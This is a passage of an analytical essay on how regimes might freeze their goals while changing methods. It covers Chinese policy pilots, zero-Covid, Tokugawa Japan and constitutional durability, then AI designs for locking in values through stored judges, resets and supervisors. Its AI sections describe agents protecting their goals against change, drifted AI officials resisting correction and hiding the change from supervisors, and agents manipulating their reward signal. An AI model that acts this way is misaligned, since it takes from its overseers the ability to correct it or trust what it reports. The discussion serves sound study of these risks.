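Pilot programs can also serve the regime when officials learn little from them. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2024), which looks at a trial of urban pension reform, argues that the government uses experiments to prepare people for changes they may dislike. Such a pilot may help the party stay in power even if it doesn't improve the policy.

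### Did Xi Jinping end the experiments?

Xi promoted "top-level design", in which the central leadership plans the measures as well as the goals. His campaign against corruption also made officials more afraid of disobeying. In 2020 the political scientists Teets and Hasmath reported that experimentation had fallen notably, though it continued in some places where local policymakers had unusual personalities or supportive peers. Asia Society's *The End of Experimentation and Aspiration in Xi Jinping’s China* (2023) also argues that Xi has changed the incentives that drove earlier growth.

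Some counts show a decline in policy experiments. In Wang and Yang's data, the number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. They attribute part of the fall to ministries taking direct control of their local branches. Heilmann found that about 30% of national documents on economic reform referred to experiments in their titles in the first two decades of reform. The share was still over 20% in 2003, but it has not risen above 10% since 2015.

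Heffer and Schubert (2023) reach a different conclusion in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*. They examined more than 3,000 regulations that ten city governments issued between 2010 and 2019, and counted those that authorized, called for or built on a local experiment. The share of such regulations fell in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014 and then recovered, and only one city showed a slight decline over the whole period.

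Heffer and Schubert argue that Chinese officials must now experiment with policy. Earlier leaders rewarded officials who experimented but did not punish those who didn't. Under Xi, the party began to punish "inaction" in 2015, and since 2019 its rules have denied good evaluations to officials who lack initiative. Even a cautious official in Ganzhou, a poor inland city, tried a new policy to attract foreign investors when he was 59 and close to retirement. Heffer and Schubert acknowledge that their two case studies can't support large claims.

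The two sides partly count different things. Even if a ministry starts fewer pilots, cities may issue many documents about each one. The Tokyo Foundation found that 52% of national documents mentioning Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade manufacturing, also mentioned pilot projects, as did 74% of city documents. But officials who must be seen to experiment have good reason to call ordinary work a pilot, so counting the word probably overstates how much they actually experiment.

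In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced 115,679 Chinese policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of the policies began with local governments, and nearly a quarter of these eventually gained central support. When the official who had created a policy left, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40%.

The balance shifted after 2013. SCCEI's *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a summary of the same research from a Stanford University centre, gives the main changes:

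| | Before 2013 | After 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Central policies as a share of local governments' policies | About 30% | Over 40% |
| Prefectures that a typical central policy reached | About 10 | Nearly 30 |
| Prefectures that a typical local policy reached | About 5 | About 5 |
| What raised an official's chance of promotion by about 8% | New local policies | Fast, full compliance |

Local governments also became twice as likely to copy central policies exactly. So experiments continue, but more of the ideas come from Beijing and fewer officials adapt them to local conditions. *Institutionalized trial and error*, a 2025 article on China's rural reform zones, similarly finds that the zones still test new policies, but under more formal rules.

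Centralizing industrial policy has been costly. Luo and colleagues estimate that policies set by the centre suit local industries 18–22% less well than policies set locally, as when provinces with little wind had to build wind farms. They put the loss at about 400 billion yuan of output. Centralization also helps spread good ideas, because Beijing can order officials to adopt policies they would otherwise avoid copying from rivals, but the costs were more than four times as large as this benefit.

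Those estimates measure output, exports and patents, but the party has other goals too. The central government gave more weight than local governments did to national security and the environment. A ruler who valued control above growth might accept these losses, so the estimates are weak evidence that the regime is in danger.

### Problems that pilots did not solve

Experiments had also run into trouble before Xi, especially in sectors where many organizations depend on one another. In the 1990s and 2000s, China's aviation authority used tight central control to turn a dangerous airline industry into one of the safest in the world. The same control has made it hard to reduce delays. Pilots and air traffic controllers fear dismissal if they try something new, and the armed forces control at least 70% of the airspace. In 2013, eight airports tried letting planes take off before they had a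 landing slot. More flights left on time, but planes had to circle their destinations.

Financial regulators had trouble learning from failure. They opened a stock market for young technology companies in 2009 and another in 2012. Both times, they relaxed some requirements but kept state approval of new listings. When the markets disappointed, nobody could tell whether the rules were too loose or the state was too cautious, so regulators tried much the same combination again.

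Food safety suffered from too little central control. Each province developed its own model farms and standards, and these conflicted once food began to travel across the country. After inspectors found banned drugs in farmed turbot from Shandong in 2006, several big cities barred the province's fish, and the central government did not settle the dispute over standards.

These cases count against the idea that Xi's centralization is the only reason experiments fail. They also suggest a limit to what pilots can test. A county can test a new tax, but it can't test a national air traffic system or food market by itself, because the results depend on what everyone else does.

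### Zero-Covid

Heilmann wrote in 2009 that a disruptive crisis is the hard test of whether a political system can adapt. The Covid-19 pandemic was such a crisis. After the first outbreak in Wuhan, the government used lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine to eliminate the virus wherever it appeared. This "zero-Covid" policy worked well for almost two years. By the end of 2021, China had officially recorded fewer than 5,000 deaths, while the United States had recorded more than 800,000.

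The much more contagious Omicron variant then made the policy far more burdensome. In the spring of 2022, Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people to their homes for about two months. The government kept the policy anyway, and Xi defended it at the party congress in October. Local officials could lose their jobs over an outbreak but rarely over excessive restrictions, so few had reason to try a gentler approach.

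When the central government eased some rules in November, the city of Shijiazhuang closed many of its free testing sites. Many people thought this was a trial reopening, but the city brought back mass testing about a week later. On 24 November a fire in a locked-down district of Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed the restrictions for trapping the victims. Protests spread to several large cities, and some protesters called for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of the policy nationwide.

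The government had not prepared for the end of its zero-COVID policy. In late November 2022, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster, although an outbreak in Hong Kong early that year had killed thousands of old people, most of them unvaccinated. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle later estimated about 1.9 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the two months after the policy ended. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on obituaries at three universities and on internet searches, but it is many times the roughly 60,000 hospital deaths that the government reported for the first five weeks.

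China's handling of zero-Covid was close to the opposite of experimentation under hierarchy. The government kept a policy that had once worked, then abandoned it everywhere at once. Regional trials during 2022 could have shown how to reopen with fewer deaths and given the government time to vaccinate the old. The sceptics are right that suppressing variation can leave a regime badly prepared for a new threat.

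But the regime survived. It reversed its most prominent policy within about a month, and Xi began his third term as president in March 2023. It is hard to know why the reversal came when it did, because the protests, the economic damage and the spread of the virus, which had already reached about 40,000 recorded cases a day, were all reasons to end the policy. If the virus was escaping control anyway, the government may have been accepting defeat more than correcting a mistake.

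### What stayed fixed?

The party has held a monopoly on power since 1949, but its aims have changed greatly. MERICS, a German research institute on China, says a party meeting in December 1978 marked a decisive shift from ideological struggle to economic development. Under Mao the party tried to abolish private business, but in 2002 it formally opened its membership to business owners. Its constitution still names communism as its ultimate goal.

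Mao had tried to prevent this. He launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 partly to remove leaders he believed would take China down "the capitalist road", and he twice purged Deng. But his control of the party did not bind his successors to his goals, and a little over two years after his death, Deng was the most powerful man in the country.

In March 1979, soon after the reforms began, Deng named four principles that nobody could question, including the leadership of the Communist Party. These limits also apply to experiments. Local officials could test almost any way of running a factory, but not a way of replacing the party. Heffer and Schubert mention trials of local elections in Sichuan that the central government stopped even though they were popular.

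On a plain reading, the Chinese Communist Party has kept power while its goals have changed. One could argue that its real terminal goal was always to keep power, and that this goal never changed. But the main evidence for that would be the party's survival, and the same argument would work for any party that dropped its founding beliefs and stayed in office.

The vagueness of those goals may even have helped. Heilmann points out that China's leaders never agreed on what the state sector should look like after the reforms, and that policy objectives keep changing as people learn. The trials helped leaders decide what they wanted as well as how to get it. A regime committed to one exact vision of society would have had to reject many of the results that made China's experiments useful. Whether a regime can experiment with some of its features is a separate question from which others it would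 have to keep fixed.

It is also uncertain how much the experiments helped the party survive. They probably helped it deliver growth, and Yang argues in *China: Autocracy 2.0* (2024) that economic incentives gave people a stake in the regime. He warns that the regime might return to cruder methods of control as growth slows. But the party had already survived the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions, and in 1989 it used the army to crush mass protests in Beijing. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 with far less reform and through a famine, so a communist regime can outlast the Soviet Union without experimenting as China did.

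## What would a regime have to freeze in order to last unchanged?

The Chinese Communist Party has changed most of its policies while refusing to share power. Other rulers have tried to preserve much more, including offices, social ranks and even weapons. How hard this is depends on which of four things they want to freeze.

A regime could freeze a terminal goal, such as that everyone keeps the true faith. It could also freeze an institutional form, which is a set of offices and procedures such as a monarchy or a two-chamber parliament. Two other candidates are a status order, which settles who ranks above whom, and a level of technology, which is the tools and techniques people use.

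| What stays fixed | What rulers must suppress | What may still vary | What forces a choice between change and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal goal | Rival goals, and new readings of the old one | Laws, technology, organization, even the rulers | A threat that only forbidden methods can meet |
| Institutional form | Changes to offices and procedures | Policies and officeholders | A crisis the offices lack the power to handle, or a leader who won't accept their limits |
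| Status order | Movement between ranks, and anything that makes the top rank dispensable | Rulers, beliefs, most tools | A weapon or trade that works best in the hands of the lower ranks |
| Level of technology | Inventions, imports and foreign knowledge | Rulers, laws, art, belief | Better-equipped outsiders, a new disease or an exhausted resource |

### Guns and rank in Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1868, is the best-known example of a society that supposedly gave up a technology. Japanese armies had used guns widely in the civil wars of the 1500s. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the country then went back to the sword and stayed almost free of guns for more than two centuries. Perrin thought this proved that people can control technology, according to *a giant step back* (1979), a review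 of the book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. The reviewer doubted that one oddity from a closed, feudal country at peace could prove this.

Japanese historians reject the story itself. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects their evidence that people of every class owned guns. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. Farmers used them to hunt and to drive boar and deer off their crops. The "sword hunt" of 1588 was mostly meant to stop farmers from carrying swords, so that anyone could tell a farmer from a warrior.

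The rulers were therefore mainly protecting a status order. They did restrict technology too, by requiring gunsmiths in the main centres to get approval for sales, and gun production fell steeply in the late 1600s. But peace also left the lords with little reason to want better guns. Flintlocks reached Japan by 1643 but never caught on. Romanchev (2024), in *Guns for the Samurai*, notes that Japanese armies used nearly the same matchlocks in the 1850s as in the 1540s.

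This arrangement lasted until 1853, when American warships came to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate began to rearm. It planned to make 10,000 muskets in 1855, according to lecture notes by the historian Toru Hoya, and had about 8,000 by 1861. By then they were out of date. In one test that Hoya cites, marksmen firing at a large target 300 yards away hit it with 16% of their musket shots and 55% of their shots from a newer type of rifle.

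Japan then imported weapons on a huge scale. Romanchev reports that about 517,000 or 607,000 small arms, depending on the source, entered its main ports between 1863 and 1869. Hellyer and Fuess conclude in *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (2020) that demand for foreign weapons overshadowed every other kind of international trade.

The new rifles threatened the warriors' rank as well as their tactics. At a contest in the Satsuma domain in 1865, a master of the matchlock and his best pupils repeatedly missed a metal target 200 yards away or barely scratched it. An 11-year-old boy with an American rifle drove his bullets halfway through it. If a boy could shoot like that, a lord had less need of men who had trained in the old arts since childhood. Between 1862 and 1867 the shogunate turned its own forces into rifle units, and conscripts came to make up half of them. Hoya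 writes that this reform affected the very existence of the warrior class.

The shogunate would lose battles if it kept the warriors' privileges, but arming commoners would undermine the order it stood for. It gave commoners rifles, but the Chōshū domain, whose riflemen fought in loose formation from behind cover, still defeated the shogunate's army in 1866. A new government replaced the shogunate in 1868 and introduced universal conscription in 1873. Jaundrill's *Samurai to Soldier* (2016) treats the conscript army as the culmination of earlier military changes, which fits the view that the old ranks were already weakening.

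Japan's shogunate lasted more than 260 years, a long time for a premodern state, though sceptics can fairly point out that it stopped improving its weapons and was unprepared for an opponent who hadn't. In 1859 it allowed arms purchases in the open ports, and in 1863 it tried to take back control of the trade. As Romanchev points out, the imported guns ended up being used in a civil war instead of a war against foreigners. The old order had depended on controlling who could buy weapons, which was much harder once foreign merchants were selling them.

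### How long constitutions last

Institutional forms leave better records than status orders because many countries write them down. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced the written constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. They counted 792 constitutional systems, including interim and reinstated ones, which lasted 17 years on average. They estimated that half are gone by age 18 and 19% reach age 50. Western European constitutions averaged 32 years and African ones about 10.

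Very few constitutions last a century. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Netherlands Implications Report* lists 14 that have, including those of the United States, Norway and the Netherlands. Sweden's lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974.

Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can obey the constitution, amend it by its own procedure, or replace it. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia won amendments that let them run again, and their constitutions survived. In 1937, Getúlio Vargas, who was barred from re-election as president of Brazil in 1938, replaced the country's three-year-old constitution.

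This suggests that a constitution will last longer if people can amend it easily, and the data support this. In the researchers' model, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, while one that is one standard deviation harder to amend has a 13% chance. Constitutions also last longer if a court can review whether laws comply with them, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

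Easier amendment may not always be better, though. Rules that any passing majority can rewrite hardly restrain anyone, and Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that an easy procedure may tempt a leader to overreach. They think the best degree of flexibility depends partly on how fast technology and other conditions change, so a rigid constitution that suits its society may do well where change is slow.

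A drafter should be careful with the figures of 70% and 13%, because the researchers estimated ease of amendment from the formal rules, such as how large a majority an amendment needs. Two of them, Ginsburg and Melton, later reported in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) that a country's amendment culture predicts constitutional change better than its formal rule does. A country that rarely amends its constitution may therefore still rarely amend it after adopting an easier procedure.

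Ginsburg and Melton's preferred model is Norway's constitution of 1814, under which one parliament proposes an amendment and the next votes on it after an election. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, they credit this flexibility for the constitution's long life. A constitution that is too rigid, they write in a passage quoted by The Local, "will force its subjects to replace it".

A constitution that survives through amendments has not stayed the same, and its survival does not show that a regime has lasted. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, outlived his dictatorship and, with many amendments, served a democracy. Conversely, adopting a new constitution need not change the kind of regime. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844 when Elkins and colleagues counted them, and they describe its government over that period as consistently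 authoritarian.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some drafters of constitutions try to freeze a few provisions and leave the rest open to change. Germany's Basic Law of 1949, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish the country's division into states or the protection of human dignity.

Portugal tried to freeze an economic system. Its 1976 constitution, written soon after a left-wing revolution, listed principles that every amendment had to respect, including collective ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 the parliament removed that principle from the list.

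Even a clause that protects itself from amendment can't prevent people from replacing the whole document. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned all amendments for ten years, but the country replaced it in 1831.

Such clauses can still help. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written rule gives people a shared definition of a violation, which makes each person more willing to resist because others will probably resist too. An unamendable clause makes a violation especially easy to recognize, but it protects nothing once the people who could defend it no longer want to.

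### Why an agent protects its goals

Any agent that plans ahead has reason to want its goals protected, so we can expect rulers to want theirs protected. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

Suppose a charity wants to plant as many trees as possible and has the money for 10,000. Somebody offers its trustees a course so persuasive that they would come out wanting only to build car parks. They would be happy with this afterwards, but they have to decide by their current goal, and the course would mean no trees instead of 10,000. So they refuse. An agent with almost any goal about the future can reason the same way, because it will achieve less of what it currently wants if its later self wants something else.

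Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. Other people may reward an agent for changing its goals. Suppose a donor offers the charity enough for another 20,000 trees if the trustees come to care equally about park benches and spend half their money on them. They would then plant 15,000 trees instead of 10,000, so even by their original goal they should accept. A ruler might gain by really coming to want revenge, if enemies can see this and are deterred. Some agents also have wishes about their own goals, like a person who wants to be less greedy. An agent that suspects it has stated its goal badly also has reason to let others correct the goal.

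The argument shows that an agent has a reason to protect its goals, but not that it can. It also treats a regime as one person. A king who cares only about his own lifetime has no reason to bind his heirs. Mao cared what came after him but could not bind his successors.

### Goals that contain their own means

Suppose that a regime does keep its goal. Whether it can still adapt depends on how many methods that goal rules out.

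A regime whose fixed goal is to keep one group in power has to rule out few policies. It can privatize farms, buy foreign weapons or reverse its religious policy without abandoning that goal. It can't use methods that would let others remove the group, which is one reason the Chinese Communist Party was reluctant to let the public supervise services such as health care.

Other goals specify how people must live, worship or rank one another, so the methods are part of the goal. If the Tokugawa had cared only about keeping their family in power, they could in principle have armed and promoted commoners long before 1853. A shogun who wanted to keep hereditary warriors above everyone else could not have done so without giving up part of that goal.

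The First Book of Maccabees gives an example of this conflict involving a ritual. In the 160s BC, Jewish rebels against the Seleucid king refused to fight on the Sabbath, and soldiers killed about a thousand of them, including women and children. Mattathias and the other survivors then decided to defend themselves if attacked on the Sabbath, since otherwise nobody would be left to keep the law.

Fighting on one Sabbath served their goal if they wanted the Sabbath to have observers for generations to come. If their goal was never to fight on the Sabbath, they gave it up. The argument from Omohundro and Bostrom applies most clearly to goals about results, such as the first. Someone who regards a rule as absolute may refuse to break it once, even to ensure that others will follow it later.

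The choice of goal can greatly affect a regime's chance of survival. Suppose there are 100 possible responses to a new threat and five of them would work. If the regime's goal permits a random 50, there is about a 97% chance that it permits at least one of the five. If the goal permits only a random ten, the chance is about 42%. The first regime has about an 87% chance of surviving five such threats, and the second about 1%.

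An enemy who knows that a regime won't fight on one day of the week will attack on that day, so real threats don't arrive at random. But a regime that faces no serious threats can survive with a very restrictive goal, as the Tokugawa did for two centuries.

The reply to the sceptics is therefore strongest for goals that place few limits on methods. Forethought's examples of values that institutions might preserve include reverence for a particular religion and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. A regime could keep revering a religion with almost any economy or army. The weapons ban would be just as easy to keep in most circumstances, but it could be fatal to the regime if a rival had the weapons.

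### Do vague goals count as stable?

A regime can also gain room to adapt by stating its goal vaguely. The United States Constitution is hard to amend, and Boston Review attributes its survival partly to changing interpretations of broad terms such as "commerce" and "equal protection". The equal protection clause has been in the text since 1868. The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that it allowed racially segregated railway carriages, then in 1954 that it forbade segregated public schools.

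On one view, the goal never changed and the judges of 1954 understood it better. On another, the country adopted a new goal and kept the old words. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in can be applied without settling this, because it depends on how far the range of likely outcomes has narrowed. By that definition, the stable wording had not locked in a policy on schools, because someone in 1868 who knew that the phrase would survive could not have deduced whether schools would be segregated a century later.

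A vague goal can help a regime survive, but the vaguer the goal, the less the regime's survival achieves for the people who chose it. A vague goal also gives power to whoever interprets it. A founder who wants a regime to pursue "justice" forever has to fix either what the word means or who decides what it means, and fixing who decides only works if later judges think as the first ones did.

A precise goal becomes ambiguous when something happens that the people who set it never imagined. For example, a law that reserves the priesthood for human beings born in the holy city doesn't make clear whether someone born on a ship in its harbour is eligible. Forethought suggests that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such cases by halting philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress. Its rulers would then be trying to freeze technology as well as a goal, which would require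 suppressing far more than rival beliefs.

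## Could AI officials keep a regime's goals fixed while changing its methods?

A regime's founders can't rule on new cases after they die, such as whether a child born on a ship in the holy city's harbour may become a priest. In the Forethought paper *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that a regime could store its goals as a mind that can judge such cases, while other AI systems do its daily work. Those systems could change the regime's laws, weapons and economy as often as needed, provided that the stored mind would approve.

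The design works only if engineers can build AI with whatever goals a regime chooses, which nobody can yet do reliably. The three think a regime would need to solve only an easier version of this problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a regime without serious rivals could ban all other AI and take as long as it liked to study its own.

### How the design works

Writing preserves only a little of what a person thought, so nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have made of a dilemma that modern technology creates. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation, a digital copy of a human brain that thinks as the person did, or an AI that had spent a long time with the founders, learning how they wanted it to treat unusual cases.

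A computer stores a mind as digits, and engineers can repair damaged digits exactly. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit and regularly reset them all to the value most of them have. Similarly, several machines can do each step of a calculation and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines per step as one of a million.

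These methods fail if one accident damages every copy at once, as a meteor would if they were all in the same computer. The regime would keep its judges, and everything else it needs to recover, in many places. Suppose it has five sites, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day, and it rebuilds a lost site within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 1 in 10¹⁵. The chance of that happening at least once in a million years is about 1 in 2.7 million. The serious dangers would be worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks.

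An AI judge would learn from the cases it heard, and this might change its values. So for each important case the regime would start a fresh copy from the original state and tell it only what it needed to know. It could start several copies, brief each differently, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the verdict.

A regime couldn't reset its AI officials every morning, because one that runs a port has to remember its ships, and one that designs weapons has to learn things that no founder knew. Instead, the regime would reset them to a well-tested state as often as their work allowed. If a job required a long memory, systems that had changed less would supervise the one doing it. A supervisor might not know enough to choose the best weapon, but it could block a design that endangered the regime.

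Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that officials don't need to fully understand a complex goal. They would only need to want to do what the judges would decide, and to ask when unsure. This makes the judges a single point of failure, so the regime might keep several groups of them and settle any disagreement before officials act.

MacAskill endorses the design in his August 2025 Forethought essay. He compares it to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. Mao could purge Deng only during his own lifetime, but a stored Mao with loyal AI officials might have been able to veto the market reforms of 1978.

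MacAskill also imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That might work less well than using purpose-built AIs, because people's goals are partly about themselves, while an AI could be given a goal that isn't about itself. As the Forethought paper points out, copies of one person could come into conflict if each pursued its own happiness, and each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge.

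Frequent resets might also prevent the kind of collusion that Olson blamed for the decline of the Soviet economy. In his account, factory managers needed years to learn to trust one another. Officials who forgot each other every week could never build that trust. But copies of one AI might not need years to start colluding, because each could guess what the others would do.

### What a vote can correct

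The design also uses majority votes. Suppose each judge errs in 1% of cases, independently of the others. A panel of three reaches a wrong verdict only if at least two judges are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five judges, at least three must be wrong, and the probability falls to about 0.001%.

Now suppose that one case in a thousand misleads every copy. Extra judges don't help with those cases.

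| Judges | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if 1 case in 1,000 misleads every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |

Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 0.1%. If the regime decides one momentous case a year, five judges who err independently have a 99% chance of making no mistakes in a thousand years, but with the shared errors their chance is 36%.

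Voting can even make errors more likely. If a case is so confusing that each judge independently has a 60% chance of getting it wrong, the majority has a 65% chance of being wrong with three judges and a 68% chance with five.

Copies of an AI are likely to share errors because they have the same training, gaps in knowledge and weakness for certain bad arguments. In the extreme case, two identical programs given the same inputs and using no randomness will always agree, so a vote between them is worthless. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore give the voters slightly different backgrounds and recommend voting only to correct drift that is effectively random.

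Different backgrounds can't remove a flaw that every judge had from the start. The regime could make the judges' errors more independent by designing each judge separately, but then it would have to give the same goal to several different kinds of mind. If the judges disagreed, one of them might never have had the right goal. Exact copying preserves the goal better but makes the judges worse at catching each other's mistakes.

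### Why learning might change the goals

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but a program that learns can run correctly and still change its goals. In an exchange published with *The Control Problem*, an essay on whether anyone can keep advanced AI safe, a critic complains that some researchers attribute "a magical quality" to error-correcting codes, as though the codes worked at every level of a system. The Forethought paper concedes that they don't, and relies on the judges and supervisors to catch changes caused by learning.

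How much goal drift a regime would have to catch in its AI officials depends on how they hold their goals. If the goals are in a separate file that learning never changes, the regime needs to do little more than protect that file. Human values don't seem to be stored separately like this, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that change them: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Engineers might be able to build AI that is immune to the first three, but officials have to take in new information to adapt the regime's methods.

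The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI will keep its values in a separate part. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change. He adds that software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots".

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. Old programs mostly fail because people alter them or because the machines and files around them change, while a sealed copy stays exactly the same. But a regime's judges could still become obsolete as the world changes, keeping their values but understanding little of what they have to judge.

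An AI whose goals have shifted may also resist correction. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values while it works has ample opportunity to influence the update. The argument that agents protect their goals applies to their current goals, so an official whose goal had drifted would have as much reason to protect the new goal as it once had to protect the old one, and good reason to hide the change from its supervisors.

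### When the concepts behind a goal change

Learning can also leave a goal without a clear meaning. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell whether it is achieving its goal.

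*Ontological crisis*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person who loses faith in God and may then find their goals obsolete or even nonsensical. The AI officials of a theocracy would face a similar crisis if they concluded that the god they served did not exist.

De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate a goal from an old model into a new one. In his test case, an agent's model is a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

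His program searched for the translation that made the two models agree best about how the agent would move and what it would see. The best result from ten runs was this:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First (left end) |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second or third, with about equal weight |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth (right end) |

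The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

The result is less reassuring if the original goal was to stand on the third square. In a corridor of four squares, the third from the left is also the second from the right, but in a corridor of five, the second from the right is the fourth square. De Blanc's translation gives full value to the fourth square and about half to the third, though a founder who had counted from the left would have wanted the third. The original goal doesn't determine which square is right, because the founder never had to choose between counting from the left and counting from the right.

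De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and requires too much computation for large ones. He also considered defining a goal by what the agent senses, since its possible sensations stay the same when its theories change. He found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might manipulate its own reward signal instead of changing that world.

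William Gillis goes further in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, concluding that an AI capable of pioneering science will have to be open to changes in its values. If he is right, no regime can have both inventive officials and fixed goals. But many changes of theory leave goals unchanged. Physicists who accepted quantum mechanics went on heating their houses to the same temperature, because the new theory still explains how thermometers work. A regime could also leave its science to systems that have no control over its goals. Goals are most at risk of changing when they depend on a claim that might turn out to be false, such as that a god exists.

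### Drift, or a correct response to news?

Suppose a regime's founders ban meat because they think it wrong to kill animals. A century later, engineers learn to grow meat without killing animals, and the AI officials want to allow it. The officials may have drifted from the founders' goal or correctly applied it to a new fact.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer three tests. They would suspect drift in any of these cases:

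1. The founders stated their values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the officials now contradict them.
2. A short but faithful summary of what the officials want would convince a less informed version of the same AI that they had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
3. The verdict depends on things that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

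The first test settles the matter only if the founders wrote something like "no meat, whatever it comes from".

For the second, the regime could consult a copy of the original judge. The copy might object if told that people were eating meat again, but agree if told that they were eating food for which no animal had died. Both summaries are true, so somebody has to decide which is faithful. The copy could question the officials at length before answering, but the more it learned from them, the less it would remain the unchanged judge the regime wanted to consult.

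This test can also give false alarms. A judge that knew only the medicine of 1700 might be appalled to learn that doctors were infecting healthy children with cowpox, even though this protected the children from smallpox.

For the third test, the regime would brief many copies of an AI official, presenting the material in different orders. If the copies reached different verdicts, the briefing must have influenced the outcome. If they agreed, they might still all be making the same mistake.

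Checking officials against the original judge is safer than checking them against the previous generation. Suppose each generation's goals turn one degree further from the founders', and a supervisor notices only differences of two degrees or more. If each generation supervises the next, nobody ever objects, and after 90 generations the regime's goals are 90 degrees from the founders'. The original judge would object to the second generation. But the judge would have to keep learning about the world over the centuries to understand new cases, and that learning could shift its own values.

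MacAskill's comparison shows how hard it can be to say what the founders would want. In 1791, three years after ratification, Hamilton argued that the Constitution allowed a national bank and Madison argued that it did not. By 1816 Madison, then president, had accepted that precedent had settled the question, and he signed the charter of a second national bank. Anyone storing a copy of Madison to consult later would therefore have to choose which year's views to preserve.

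A founder can avoid part of this problem by fixing a procedure instead of an outcome. The Forethought paper mentions institutions that would resist all changes except those from sources they endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Changes from those sources would not count as drift, but the founder would have less control over the regime's eventual goals.

### Refusing to hear the argument

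Some argument might keep convincing the well-informed judges while horrifying the others. As a last resort, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write, the regime could refuse to consider it. The regime would settle for an option that was certainly not catastrophic, though not the best, and use simpler AI to recognize the argument and keep it from reaching its other systems. A very cautious regime could go further and halt progress in philosophy or even technology. They observe that even incoherent values might last this way, because nobody would make the philosophical progress that could expose the incoherence.

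MacAskill describes a similar choice for individuals in his Forethought essay. With enough control over their own minds, religious zealots might make themselves permanently certain of their faith, whatever the evidence. Officials with the same certainty would spare a theocracy its ontological crisis. But if the faith taught that prayer protects cities from plague, no evidence could change their minds about that either.

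Refusing arguments protects the goal but gives up some learning, which is the tradeoff the sceptics described. How much learning the regime loses depends on how much it has to refuse. Engineers can improve a turbine without thinking about ethics, but other inventions raise questions about values that are hard to avoid. For example, a regime that wants everyone to keep the true faith can't employ emulated people without deciding whether "everyone" includes them.

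Like a restrictive goal, even a narrow ban on research could be dangerous if threats keep coming. If the regime bans a tenth of all lines of research, and each new threat can be answered by only one line, chosen at random, the regime has a 90% chance of surviving one threat but only a 12% chance of surviving twenty.

A ban is also hard to enforce, because a filter has to recognize dangerous arguments in forms nobody has seen before. A simple AI may miss such an argument, and a smarter one may be convinced by it. The regime sometimes has no safe option to fall back on, for example when it must decide whether to strike first at an enemy that may be about to attack.

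Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that moral inquiry might lead everyone who pursues it far enough to very similar conclusions. If so, a wide variety of values could be stable only in institutions that refused to do some of that inquiry. They hope such institutions would not be very common.

### How confident are the supporters?

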